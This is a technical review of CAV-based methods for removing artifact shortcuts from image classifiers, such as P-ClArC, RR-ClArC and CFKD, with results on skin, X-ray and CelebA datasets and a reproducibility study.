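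The choice among regression CAVs also matters. On the vision transformer, the SVM-CAV lowered accuracy on timestamped images from 67% without correction to 61%. On VGG-16, it raised accuracy on brightened X-rays by 20 points but lowered accuracy on clean ones by 9 points, while the pattern-CAV did not reduce clean accuracy. This may be because a strong penalty along a poor direction suppresses the artifact only by weakening much of the head as well.

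Pahde and colleagues also tested the corrected networks along the true artifact direction. In the TCAV score, they replaced the CAV with the actual change in each image's activations when the artifact was added, to avoid testing a network with the same vector used to correct it. On brightened X-rays with VGG-16, the score's distance from 0.5 fell from 0.29 to 0.14 after correction with the pattern-CAV, but only to 0.24 or 0.25 with the other CAVs.

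Even with the true direction, though, the TCAV score can be misleading. For the timestamp on VGG-16, logistic regression brought the score closer to 0.5 than the pattern-CAV did (0.07 away, against 0.10), but its accuracy was 32 points lower. This may be because large slopes of opposite sign cancelled out. Heatmaps agreed better with accuracy in this case. The timestamp's share of the relevance fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-CAV but stayed at 54% or above with the others.

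The test on a natural artifact was less informative. The researchers cut band-aids out of skin photographs and pasted them onto clean ones. EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer lost only 5 to 7 points of accuracy when the band-aid appeared, and no correction recovered more than 1 point. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 75% to 79% with the pattern-CAV and to 76–78% with the others. The evidence that better alignment helps therefore comes mostly from planted artifacts.

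### The thinner evidence for A-ClArC

Dreyer and colleagues used A-ClArC only with the pattern-CAV, and Pahde and colleagues' 2025 experiments used only RR-ClArC. *PatClArC* (Pahde, Weber and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the 2025 paper, comes closest to a test of A-ClArC. It fine-tuned small networks with A-ClArC, using either SVM-CAVs or pattern-CAVs.

The experiments used handwritten digits, where the artifact was a color, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The artifact in the photographs was either a white box in the corner or a faint "8" laid over the picture. A-ClArC was applied either to the pixels or after the first convolutional layer, and the classifiers were fine-tuned for five epochs.

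When the artifact appeared in 10% of one class, pattern-CAVs worked better than SVM-CAVs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with the artifact almost matched accuracy on clean images. A harder version of the test added the artifact to 1% of the images in every class and relabeled those images as the target class. Applied to the pixels, A-ClArC with an SVM-CAV raised accuracy only from 28% to 49% for the faint "8" and from 16% to 34% for the box. Pattern-CAVs recovered most of the lost accuracy.

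So A-ClArC also depends on the CAV, at least in small networks at or near the input, where artifacts such as the faint "8" are close to a fixed shift. But the comparison relates accuracy to the type of CAV, not to a measured cosine, and it does not test sensitivity along the true direction after the correction. No published study seems to do for A-ClArC what the 2025 paper does for RR-ClArC, or to run both methods with the same faulty CAV, so it is unknown which method tolerates a given error better. A study could test this fairly easily with a planted artifact by rotating the true direction by a known angle, correcting the network with each method, and measuring biased accuracy.

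A-ClArC may be more fragile than RR-ClArC because it requires both a direction and a distance to move each image, and errors in the artifact labels affect that distance. RR-ClArC requires only a direction, because the user can adjust the penalty strength to make up for a CAV that is too long or too short.

### Wrong labels and few samples

Suppose 30% of the images labeled as having the artifact are clean, and that these mistakes are random. The average of the labeled group then lies 70% of the way from the clean average to the true artifact average, so the pattern-CAV is 30% shorter but points in the same direction. RR-ClArC's penalty falls to 49% of its size with correct labels, and a larger $\lambda$ restores it. A-ClArC, however, adds the artifact at 70% strength, and rescaling the CAV to length 1 does not help, because the target average is wrong too.

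When Pahde and colleagues mislabeled a growing share of clean images for the timestamp artifact on VGG-16, the alignment of the pattern-CAV stayed high, while that of regression CAVs fell rapidly. Labeling mistakes that depend on image content are more dangerous because they bring other features into the CAV. SpRAy can make such mistakes on watermarked cartons with clearly visible cardboard.

A small number of artifact images is a problem even when every label is correct. If the noise variances of all neurons add up to $V$, and the artifact shift has length $D$, the pattern-CAV's cosine with the true direction is roughly

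$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2 + V\,(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)}},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of images with and without the artifact. Take 512 neurons with unit variance, a shift of length 5 and 1,000 clean images. The cosine is then about 0.57 with 10 artifact images, 0.90 with 100 and 0.98 with 1,000. These are invented figures, but they show how small errors in hundreds of neurons add up.

Even with unlimited clean images, the cosine in the first case would be only 0.57. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that a CAV's variance falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random comparison images. The result covers CAVs computed from differences of averages, logistic regression, and SVMs. But it holds the concept images fixed, so even with many random images, the CAV's direction still depends on which concept images were collected. For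 a rare artifact, the shortage of concept images limits how well the direction can be estimated. In Pahde and colleagues' test with fewer artifact images, pattern-CAVs stayed more precise than regression CAVs.

*α-TCAV* (2026) and Wenkmann and Garreau both point out that a stable CAV does not guarantee a stable TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau trace the remaining variation to images whose slope along the CAV is zero, where a tiny change in the CAV determines the sign. RR-ClArC is designed to push slopes toward zero, so TCAV scores may be especially unreliable after a successful correction.

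### Features that occur together with the artifact

Pattern-CAVs are robust only to noise that is unrelated to the artifact label. A second feature that often occurs with the artifact, like the corner text on carton images, enters the CAV in proportion to how much more frequent it is in images with the artifact than in images without it. More data does not remove this effect.

Erogullari and colleagues created such a case with CelebA. They put a timestamp on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others, then added a white box to 50% of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without. The timestamp's pattern-CAV therefore contains 0.4 times the effect of the box. If the two effects are perpendicular and equally large, this alone lowers the cosine to 0.93. If the box has twice the effect of the timestamp, the cosine is 0.78, as low as for the separator in the two-neuron example.

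P-ClArC with this CAV slightly improved VGG-16's accuracy on timestamped portraits but significantly reduced it on clean ones. After the researchers made the CAVs of the box, the timestamp and CelebA's 40 attributes nearly perpendicular, P-ClArC performed well on both kinds of portrait.

The box is unlikely to have caused the loss on clean portraits, which contain no boxes. Hair color is a more likely cause. The paper's definitions suggest that the CAVs were computed from all portraits, not just blond ones. If at least a tenth of the portraits are blond, about nine in ten timestamped portraits are blond, so the timestamp's CAV would contain much of the direction for blond hair. Computing the CAV within the blond class would avoid that error, but not the one from the box. Erogullari and colleagues did not test A-ClArC or RR-ClArC, whose classification loss could repair some of the damage.

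Class Artifact Compensation checked the new CAVs using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the CAV than a random image without it. AUROC measures how well a CAV separates the two groups of images, so a higher value doesn't show that the CAV's direction is more accurate. In the two-neuron example, the wrong vector has an AUROC of 0.88 and the right one 0.76. The improved accuracy is better evidence that the timestamp's CAV had become more useful.

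Correlated features may also explain an exception to the pattern-CAV's lead. In a revised version of *PatClArC*, RR-ClArC for ResNet-18 on brightened X-rays reached 67% with the pattern-CAV and 74% with logistic regression. The researchers suggest that other relevant signals may have correlated with the artifact direction.

### Heatmaps that look right

The true direction is unknown for a natural artifact, so people often check a CAV with a heatmap. They compute the dot product of the CAV and the activations, then trace it back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation. Dreyer and colleagues found this informative for collars, because the heatmaps of the SVM and ridge CAVs sometimes highlighted the background, while the pattern-CAV's highlighted the collar. But for the three planted artifacts, the heatmaps of all the CAVs looked equally good, even though the CAVs' cosines with the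 true direction ranged from below 0.6 to above 0.9.

The two-neuron example suggests why a heatmap that highlights the artifact is weak evidence that the CAV's angle is accurate. The dot product rises by 1 when the artifact appears, whether the CAV is $(1, 0)$ or $(1, -0.8)$. Both vectors detect the artifact, so both can produce a heatmap that highlights it. A heatmap that highlights the wrong region is still a warning.

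Pahde and colleagues collected the image regions that most strongly activated the neurons with the largest entries in each CAV. For the timestamp on skin photographs, the pattern-CAV's top neurons responded to timestamps, while several of the SVM-CAV's responded to unrelated features.

### The choice of layer

Each CAV is specific to one layer, and an artifact that is close to a fixed shift in one layer may not be in another. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Nicolson and colleagues showing that CAVs for one concept are inconsistent across layers and can depend on where the concept appears in the image. Keeping only the largest value from each filter's grid, as Dreyer and colleagues did, removes most of the dependence on position but discards information about how much of the image the artifact covers.

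The layer may matter as much as the type of CAV. In the revised *PatClArC*, the researchers corrected EfficientNet-B0 after its last convolutional layer and reached 50% on brightened X-rays with an SVM-CAV and 61% with a pattern-CAV. In the 2025 version, they corrected it at one of the last three convolutional layers and reached 75% with both. The uncorrected network scored 46% each time. Both CAVs improved between versions by more than the 11-point difference between them in the revised version, but other settings may also have changed, so the layer is only a possible cause.

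## Correcting artifacts in medical data

In the ISIC skin photographs, band-aids appear only next to harmless moles. A network can therefore learn that a band-aid means a benign lesion, and may then miss a melanoma next to one. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* tests several corrections on medical data with such artifacts. The tests are part of Reveal2Revise, a cycle in which researchers find an artifact, model it, correct the network and check it again, repeating as needed.

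### Datasets, artifacts and labels

| Dataset | Task | Natural artifacts | Inserted artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019: 25,331 skin photographs | eight types of lesion | band-aids, rulers, skin markers, lamp reflections | black circle, as if seen through a microscope, on 20% of melanomas |
| HyperKvasir: 10,662 images of the digestive tract | disease or no disease | insertion tubes, mainly in images without disease | timestamp on 10% of images with disease |
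| CheXpert: 28,878 chest X-rays | enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or not | pacemakers, mainly with enlarged hearts | extra brightness on 10% of X-rays with enlarged hearts |
| PTB-XL: 21,837 ten-second heart recordings (ECGs) | 23 heart conditions | none | constant high signal in the first second of one of the 12 channels, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

The researchers knew which samples they had inserted artifacts into, but the resulting labels still contain some errors because a few supposedly clean skin photographs already had a dark microscope border. They used existing labels from other researchers for band-aids, rulers and pacemakers.

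They also propose a way to label images with less work. A person picks out a few affected images with SpRAy or a similar method, computes a CAV from them, and ranks the remaining images by their component along the CAV. The person then inspects only the top of the list, corrects the labels and repeats the process. With this ranking, they found rulers and pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels. How well the ranking works depends heavily on the layer. For pacemakers in VGG-16, average precision (which is 1 if every affected image ranks above every clean one) was 0.16 after the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 after the tenth.

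The researchers tested correction only on the four inserted artifacts. They compared RR-ClArC, P-ClArC, Reactive ClArC and RRR, but left out A-ClArC. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer for the images, and a one-dimensional variant of ResNet-50 for the ECGs. They had no RRR results for CheXpert because brightness has no outline to mask.

### RR-ClArC against the other corrections

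The table gives accuracy in percent, first on clean test images and then on test images that all contain the artifact.

| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | RRR | P-ClArC | Reactive ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | VGG-16 | 85 / 25 | 82 / 73 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 | 82 / 64 |
| ISIC | ResNet-50 | 87 / 28 | 84 / 51 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 86 / 76 |
| ISIC | ViT | 81 / 27 | 77 / 59 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 31 |
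| HyperKvasir | VGG-16 | 97 / 67 | 97 / 96 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 | 96 / 95 |
| HyperKvasir | ResNet-50 | 97 / 62 | 97 / 82 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 97 / 96 |
| HyperKvasir | ViT | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 42 |
| CheXpert | VGG-16 | 83 / 53 | – | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 | 83 / 82 |
| CheXpert | ResNet-50 | 81 / 44 | – | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 | 82 / 79 |
| CheXpert | ViT | 80 / 25 | – | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 31 |

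RR-ClArC works very well on the two convolutional networks. Averaged over the six settings, it raises accuracy on the biased set from about 47% to 82% and lowers accuracy on the clean set by less than 1 point. P-ClArC reaches 75% on the biased set, but its clean accuracy falls from 88% to 72%. Reactive ClArC avoids almost all of that loss and does about as well as P-ClArC on the biased set, so it is a reasonable option for someone who can't fine-tune. The test sets have roughly 1,100 to 2,900 images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

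RRR scored higher than RR-ClArC on VGG-16, by 9 points for the microscope circle and 1 point for the timestamp, but lower on ResNet-50, by 25 and 14 points respectively. These results use exact masks of the inserted artifacts, which would not be available for natural artifacts. With masks derived from CAV heatmaps instead, RRR's biased accuracy was up to 3 points lower on VGG-16 and 5 to 8 points lower on ResNet-50.

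On CheXpert, the uncorrected vision transformer diagnosed an enlarged heart in 97% of the brightened X-rays that did not show one, and its accuracy was 25%. These figures imply that roughly 23% of the test X-rays show an enlarged heart, so a network that never diagnosed an enlarged heart would be about 77% accurate. P-ClArC's accuracies of 76% and 78% on brightened X-rays are no better than that. RR-ClArC's 79% and 82% are close to the networks' accuracy on clean X-rays, but even the clean accuracy is only a few points above 77%.

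On the ECGs, the artifact barely lowers the uncorrected network's accuracy, from 96% on clean recordings to 94% on those with the inserted signal, probably because accuracy is averaged over 23 conditions and the artifact mainly affects one. The shortcut is clearer in the false positive rate for that condition, which rises from close to zero on clean recordings to 43% on recordings with the artifact. RRR reduces the 43% to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%. This is the only dataset where P-ClArC clearly outperforms RR-ClArC, and it loses no accuracy on clean recordings.

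### The failure on vision transformers

RR-ClArC barely helped the vision transformer. Biased accuracy rose by 4 points on ISIC and 6 on CheXpert, and didn't change on HyperKvasir. The network still used the artifact even though the penalty worked as designed, reducing the average slope along the CAV to 0.00 on all three datasets (from 1.47 on ISIC, for example).

The researchers do not explain this, but the results suggest a reason. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are within 1 point of each other on every dataset, both clean and biased. This would be expected if the head is a single linear layer, because a zero slope and a projection would then remove the same direction. The head may well have been linear, since the researchers computed the transformer's CAVs at its last layer. If so, the problem is the direction itself. Removing it did not reduce clean accuracy and recovered almost no biased accuracy,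 so the head probably relied on it very little, with most of the artifact's effect reaching the class scores through other directions.

An SVM-CAV at that layer separated images with and without the artifact almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97 for the microscope circle and 1.0 for brightness. The artifact was therefore clearly detectable, but the CAV's direction could still be inaccurate.

In their search over penalty strengths for the vision transformer, the researchers selected $\lambda = 10$ twice and $\lambda = 50$ once, the two weakest values they tried. For the convolutional networks on the same images, they selected values between $10^9$ and $5 \cdot 10^{12}$. Stronger penalties evidently did not improve the transformer's results on the validation images, which is also consistent with its slope already being close to zero.

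RR-ClArC can still work on vision transformers, since it helped one considerably on brightened hand X-rays in the comparison of CAV types. Here, RRR, which doesn't use a CAV, raised biased accuracy on ISIC from 27% to 59%, although clean accuracy fell by 4 points. Correcting the transformer at an earlier layer would be the obvious next experiment.

### Collateral damage

On CheXpert, P-ClArC lowered VGG-16's clean accuracy from 83% to 77%. The researchers give this as their example of "collateral damage", the suppression of valid features that overlap with the CAV, but they don't say which feature was suppressed. One candidate is heart size. An enlarged heart makes a larger part of the X-ray bright, so a direction for brightness could easily also encode some information about heart size.

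RR-ClArC lost no clean accuracy with the same network and data, probably because it fine-tunes the network. The researchers explain P-ClArC's weak result with the microscope circle on VGG-16 in the same way. Clean accuracy there fell from 85% to 42%, a far larger loss than on the X-rays, and they attribute this to the network being unable to learn an alternative strategy without retraining.

### When nobody inserted the artifact

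Measuring the true artifact direction requires the same image with and without the artifact, but a hospital that has a photograph with a band-aid doesn't have the same photograph without it. Any check of the CAV therefore has to use simulated pairs.

*Reactive Model Correction* measured how lamp reflections on skin photographs change the activations of ResNet-18 by pasting reflections onto clean images. A pattern-CAV computed from these pairs of clean and edited images had an average cosine of 0.62 with the individual activation changes. A pattern-CAV computed in the usual way, from different photographs with and without a reflection, had an average cosine of only 0.47. Part of the gap arises because the first CAV was computed from the same kind of pasted reflection used in the test, but 0.47 is still low for the usual method.

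The biased test set, which consists of photographs that already contain an artifact, is poor at revealing shortcuts because the artifact mostly still appears with its usual class. The uncorrected networks scored between 79% and 84% on these photographs, with reflections, band-aids and skin markers taken together. When the researchers pasted a reflection onto every test image, the same networks scored 50%, 20% and 58%. The biased set is also very small: the reported percentages are consistent with only 56 photographs, so a single image changes the result by almost 2 points.

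In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) describe a way to automate the pasting. They turn the CAV's heatmap into a mask, cut out the artifact and insert it into other test images. They warn that the pasted artifact may cover clinically useful parts of the picture. A band-aid over a mole lowers accuracy even for a network that ignores band-aids, so a perfect correction may not raise biased accuracy to the clean level. Any mistake in the heatmap also carries over to the cut-out. For the microscope circle, heatmaps in the 2025 study highlighted only the edge.

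Pahde and colleagues ran this test on A-ClArC, P-ClArC and RRR with two natural artifacts, the band-aids and the "L" that radiologists place beside a hand to mark the left side. Averaged over three networks and both artifacts, accuracy on the biased set was 71.8% without correction, 73.5% with A-ClArC, 73.4% with RRR and 72.3% with P-ClArC. Most of A-ClArC's gain comes from one setting, the "L" marker on ResNet-18, where accuracy rose from 66.6% to 74.4%. In the other five settings, the change ranged from −0.7 to +2.0 points. On the clean set, A-ClArC lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average.

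These gains are much smaller than those for inserted artifacts, partly because the uncorrected networks lost only about 8 points when the natural artifacts appeared. The CAVs also came from a linear classifier, which probably limited A-ClArC's gains. Even with an inserted artifact, its results in the same paper were inconsistent. For a line of text on skin photographs, it raised biased accuracy from 30% to 79% on EfficientNet-B0 but only from 19% to 21% on VGG-16. The researchers suspect that the text signal in VGG-16 was too strong for fine-tuning the last layers to undo.

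There is also little evidence on how well RR-ClArC corrects natural medical artifacts. Only two recent medical tests of RR-ClArC seem to have reported numbers. In the band-aid test from the comparison of CAV types, RR-ClArC mostly made little difference. Delzer and Bender ran the other test, but had very few counterexamples to work with.

The "L" marker also shows that a yes-or-no artifact label can miss the feature a network uses. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the marker looks larger beside a young child's hand. The network can estimate age from the marker's size, but hardly from its presence alone. A CAV computed from X-rays with and without an "L" represents the marker's presence, so capturing the shortcut would require comparing large markers with small ones. Marker size does carry real information about age, because it reflects the actual size of the hand, but a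 doctor would not want a bone-age estimate to rely on it.

Pacemakers are even harder to correct for, because people have them for a medical reason. Suppose patients with pacemakers tend to have hearts of a different shape from other patients with enlarged hearts. A CAV computed within the "enlarged heart" class would then partly encode that shape, and a correction would teach the network to ignore it. Pasting pacemakers into other images does not help much, since the wires run into the heart and a cut-out would include part of the original patient's heart.

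Chest drains pose the same difficulty, because doctors insert them to treat collapsed lungs and a network can recognize the treatment instead of the disease. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who split real X-rays by whether they showed a drain. The network's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. The lower figure is the clinically relevant one, because patients with drains have already been diagnosed. Splitting real images avoids pasting, but the two groups differ in more than the drain. A treated lung may have partly expanded again, and patients without a drain may have smaller collapses that are harder to see. Some gap could therefore remain even for a network that ignores drains, and nobody knows how large it should be.

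## An independent test with very few counterexamples

Delzer and Bender's 2026 reproducibility study tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on datasets with almost no counterexamples. A counterexample is an image that breaks the link between artifact and class, such as a broom with a watermark. Like the chest-drain study, this study split its test images by class and by artifact.

Neither researcher worked on the ClArC papers. The study is less independent of Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the method that did best, because Bender led its development. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced CFKD, and its coauthor Christopher Anders also proposed ClArC. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) had already reported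 almost the same ClArC and CFKD figures for five of the nine settings, so that paper and this study don't confirm each other.

### Eight images for training, two for validation

Each dataset has two classes and one misleading feature, which plays the part of the artifact.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | is a small square dark or bright? | brightness of the background |
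| Smiling | is the person in a CelebA portrait smiling? | opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | is the person in a CelebA portrait blond? | gender |
| Camelyon17 | does a tissue image show breast cancer metastases? | color cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | is a follicle from a rat's ovary at an early stage or growing? | size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of the first four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has the artifact and 98% of the other class lacks it. In the asymmetric version, half of one class has the artifact, but only 2% of the other class does. The correlation coefficient between artifact and class is 0.96 in the symmetric version and about 0.55 in the asymmetric one. Each rare combination of class and artifact makes up 1% of the images, or 8 training and 2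 validation images. Follicles has only 1,507 images, so the researchers kept its natural correlation. Its rarest group has 93 training images.

They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for each of the nine settings. In seven settings, the network classified every training image correctly, including the counterexamples, but it had merely memorized them. On new images, its accuracy in the worst group was as low as 1%.

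The groups come from combining the two classes, A and B, with the presence (+) or absence (−) of the artifact. The average group accuracy gives all four the same weight:

$$\text{AGA} = \tfrac14\left(\text{Acc}_{A-} + \text{Acc}_{A+} + \text{Acc}_{B-} + \text{Acc}_{B+}\right).$$

The worst group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but on the test set its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst group accuracy was 1.8%. It classified the two common groups almost perfectly and misclassified nearly all counterexamples. When the classes are equally large, the average group accuracy equals the mean of the accuracies on a clean and a biased test set, so it can be roughly compared with the results of the earlier experiments.

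Delzer and Bender left out A-ClArC because it is similar to P-ClArC. But when either value of an attribute could be called the artifact, as with gender or hospital, they tried both labelings, so their search did include a form of A-ClArC under the name P-ClArC. It did not include the version that adds the artifact to only some of the images and removes the added module afterward.

### Results with correct artifact labels

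CFKD uses a generative model to alter each image until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the object itself changed or only something irrelevant. If the change is irrelevant, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, as a new counterexample.

The table gives the average group accuracy in percent, followed by the worst group accuracy.

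| Setting | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
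| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 / 22.3 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Two established methods that don't use explanations did less well. Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss, averaged 71.3%. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on an equal number of images from each group, averaged 68.8%. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images that the network had mostly memorized, whereas it normally uses images held back from training.

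RR-ClArC has a higher average group accuracy than P-ClArC in eight of the nine settings. The mean difference is 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 2 points across settings, which is moderate evidence that RR-ClArC is better here. The gap was much wider in Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, where the mean of clean and biased accuracy was about 76% for RR-ClArC and 63% for P-ClArC, and P-ClArC did worse than no correction. The gap is probably smaller here mainly because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the head after adding P-ClArC's projection and also searched for the best layer. Having only two classes may also have helped P-ClArC, since there were fewer other features for the projection to damage.

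CFKD's lead is harder to interpret. It needs no artifact labels, whereas the other methods received perfect ones. But its teacher in these tests was a second network trained on balanced data, without the misleading correlation. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that nobody has such a teacher in practice, since anyone with balanced data should train on it directly, so a human expert has to take its place. In the 2025 paper, a human teacher also improved a network on Squares with a weaker correlation, but less than the artificial teacher did.

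On symmetric Squares, CFKD reached 94.5% by retraining only the last layer, so the frozen part of the network must already have captured the brightness of the small square. RR-ClArC's head always includes the last layer, so it could in principle have found an equally good solution, but it reached only 79.6%. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages the head from using the background without steering it toward another feature. The classification loss also provides little guidance, because the model has memorized the eight counterexamples in each rare group.

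In the worst group, CFKD's lead shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.9. RR-ClArC beats CFKD in four settings, loses in four and ties in one, Follicles, where P-ClArC and Group DRO also get the same score. The percentages on Follicles are consistent with test groups of 24 and 27 images. Two thirds is a whole number of images in both groups (16 and 18), so identical scores are not much of a coincidence. With groups this small, the average group accuracy on Follicles has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the difference between P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on that measure is weak evidence that either is better.

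### Where the corrections gained little

On asymmetric Camelyon17, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 75.4% without correction. P-ClArC reached 81.5%, DFR 81.8% and Group DRO 81.0%. CFKD also brought no improvement. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered images CFKD produced but could not identify what was wrong with them. They offer no specific explanation for RR-ClArC's result.

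RR-ClArC did change the network, however. It raised the worst group accuracy from 42.1% to 54.9%, so the group that had been worst gained at least 12.8 points. Because the average hardly moved, the other three groups must have lost a total of at least about 14 points. Shifting the decision threshold would produce the same pattern. If the network classified more images as cancer, it would detect more of the cancers from the hospital that contributed few of them, but it would also produce more false positives.

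On the symmetric version, RR-ClArC started 20 points lower and reached 81.3%, the best result of any method, so the color cast itself is not an obstacle. The likely causes are therefore the CAV, the penalty strength or the choice of the final model. The paper describes the network's layers in its appendix but does not list the layer and penalty strength chosen for RR-ClArC in each setting, so readers can't narrow this down further.

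On CelebA hair color, with gender as the misleading feature, RR-ClArC gained 1.8 points in the symmetric version and 2.4 in the asymmetric one, and P-ClArC gained less. Delzer and Bender point out that gender is the most complex of the five features. A network has to infer it from beards, makeup, hairstyle, chin shape and other cues, and eight portraits can hardly represent them all. A CAV computed from so few may capture one man's beard and another's background. CelebA also contains labeling errors, which matter more in a group of eight.

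RR-ClArC raised the worst group accuracy much more than the average, from 38.2% to 55.8% in the symmetric version and from 40.6% to 66.1% in the asymmetric one, where it came within 2 points of CFKD. Since the average rose so little, losses in the other groups offset much of this gain. Someone who mainly wants to avoid failing on blond men would accept this tradeoff, but it offers almost no benefit if all groups count equally. The smallest test group has only 165 portraits, so its accuracy is uncertain by about 4 points, but the improvements are much larger.

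### Choosing a model with two images per group

Both ClArC methods require choosing a layer and a type of CAV, and RR-ClArC also requires choosing a penalty strength. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. They also used this accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

In a group of two images, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One counterexample therefore changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, as much as 49 images from a common group. If the true accuracy in both rare groups of a symmetric dataset is 70%, the average group accuracy measured on the validation set has a standard error of about 11 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 66 images in each rare group, or 6,600 validation images if each rare group still made up 1% of the set.

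A long search makes this worse. Suppose a poor model classifies half of all counterexamples correctly and a good one classifies 80% correctly. The poor model has a $0.5^4$, or 6%, chance of getting all four validation counterexamples right, and the good one has a $0.8^4$, or 41%, chance. Among 50 poor models, about three would get all four right by luck, while a single good model would probably miss at least one. Real candidates resemble one another, so their results are not independent, but the more of them the researchers compare, the more likely they are to select one that was lucky.

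Selecting settings by validation accuracy did not always give the best test accuracy. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, the researchers placed the projection after the first layer because validation accuracy was highest there, but test accuracy was highest with the projection after the sixth. On Follicles, they selected an SVM-CAV and reached 76.6%. A pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%, more than RR-ClArC's 79.8%. Selection by validation accuracy worked better for simple features, and on Squares it led to the best layer for P-ClArC, which was the first.

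An alternative would be to choose the model by its total loss. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning for several groups at once, found that with little data, tuning for the worst group can backfire and tuning by total loss is often more reliable. But total loss is a poor guide when the validation set has the same strong correlation as the training set. On symmetric Squares, a network that relied entirely on the background would classify 98% of the validation images correctly. CFKD avoids this problem by choosing the model whose altered images the teacher most often accepts as real changes of class.

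In the 2025 paper, even when the correlation was zero, RR-ClArC improved the networks about as much as CFKD did, though Bender and colleagues note that this took an extensive hyperparameter search. So not every gain comes from unlearning the artifact, and some of RR-ClArC's gain in the other settings may also have other causes.

### Labels found with SpRAy

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with artifact labels from SpRAy, which groups images by the heatmaps of their predictions. They got usable labels in only five of the nine settings. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew most of the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots of the heatmaps. They already knew which feature to look for, and someone without that knowledge would probably do worse. On the portraits, SpRAy tended to group people by background color rather than gender, and on Camelyon17 it picked out a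 black bar that covers part of a few images.

The paper contradicts itself about one of the five settings. The text lists symmetric Smiling among the datasets without usable labels, but the results, the figures on label quality and a plot of the candidate models all include it. The asymmetric version has no results.

| Setting | P-ClArC, correct labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, correct labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
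|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| Mean | 77.6 | 74.3 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Both methods lose a little over 3 points of average group accuracy, but RR-ClArC's results vary more. On Follicles it falls by 11 points, to below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On symmetric Squares it rises by 7.2 points, although SpRAy's labels there are almost identical to the correct ones. Better labels can't explain that rise, so it suggests how much the results of two nearly identical searches can differ. Delzer and Bender consider RR-ClArC less robust than P-ClArC because of this variation. However, P-ClArC also loses 9 points on asymmetric Squares, where the labels are nearly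 perfect too.

Wrong labels can distort the CAV and mislead the choice of the final model. On symmetric Smiling, the second problem was decisive. SpRAy assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. Even so, one of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores did about as well on the test set as the best model trained with correct labels. The CAV must therefore have been good enough for an effective correction, but the researchers chose a different model because of the mislabeled validation images.

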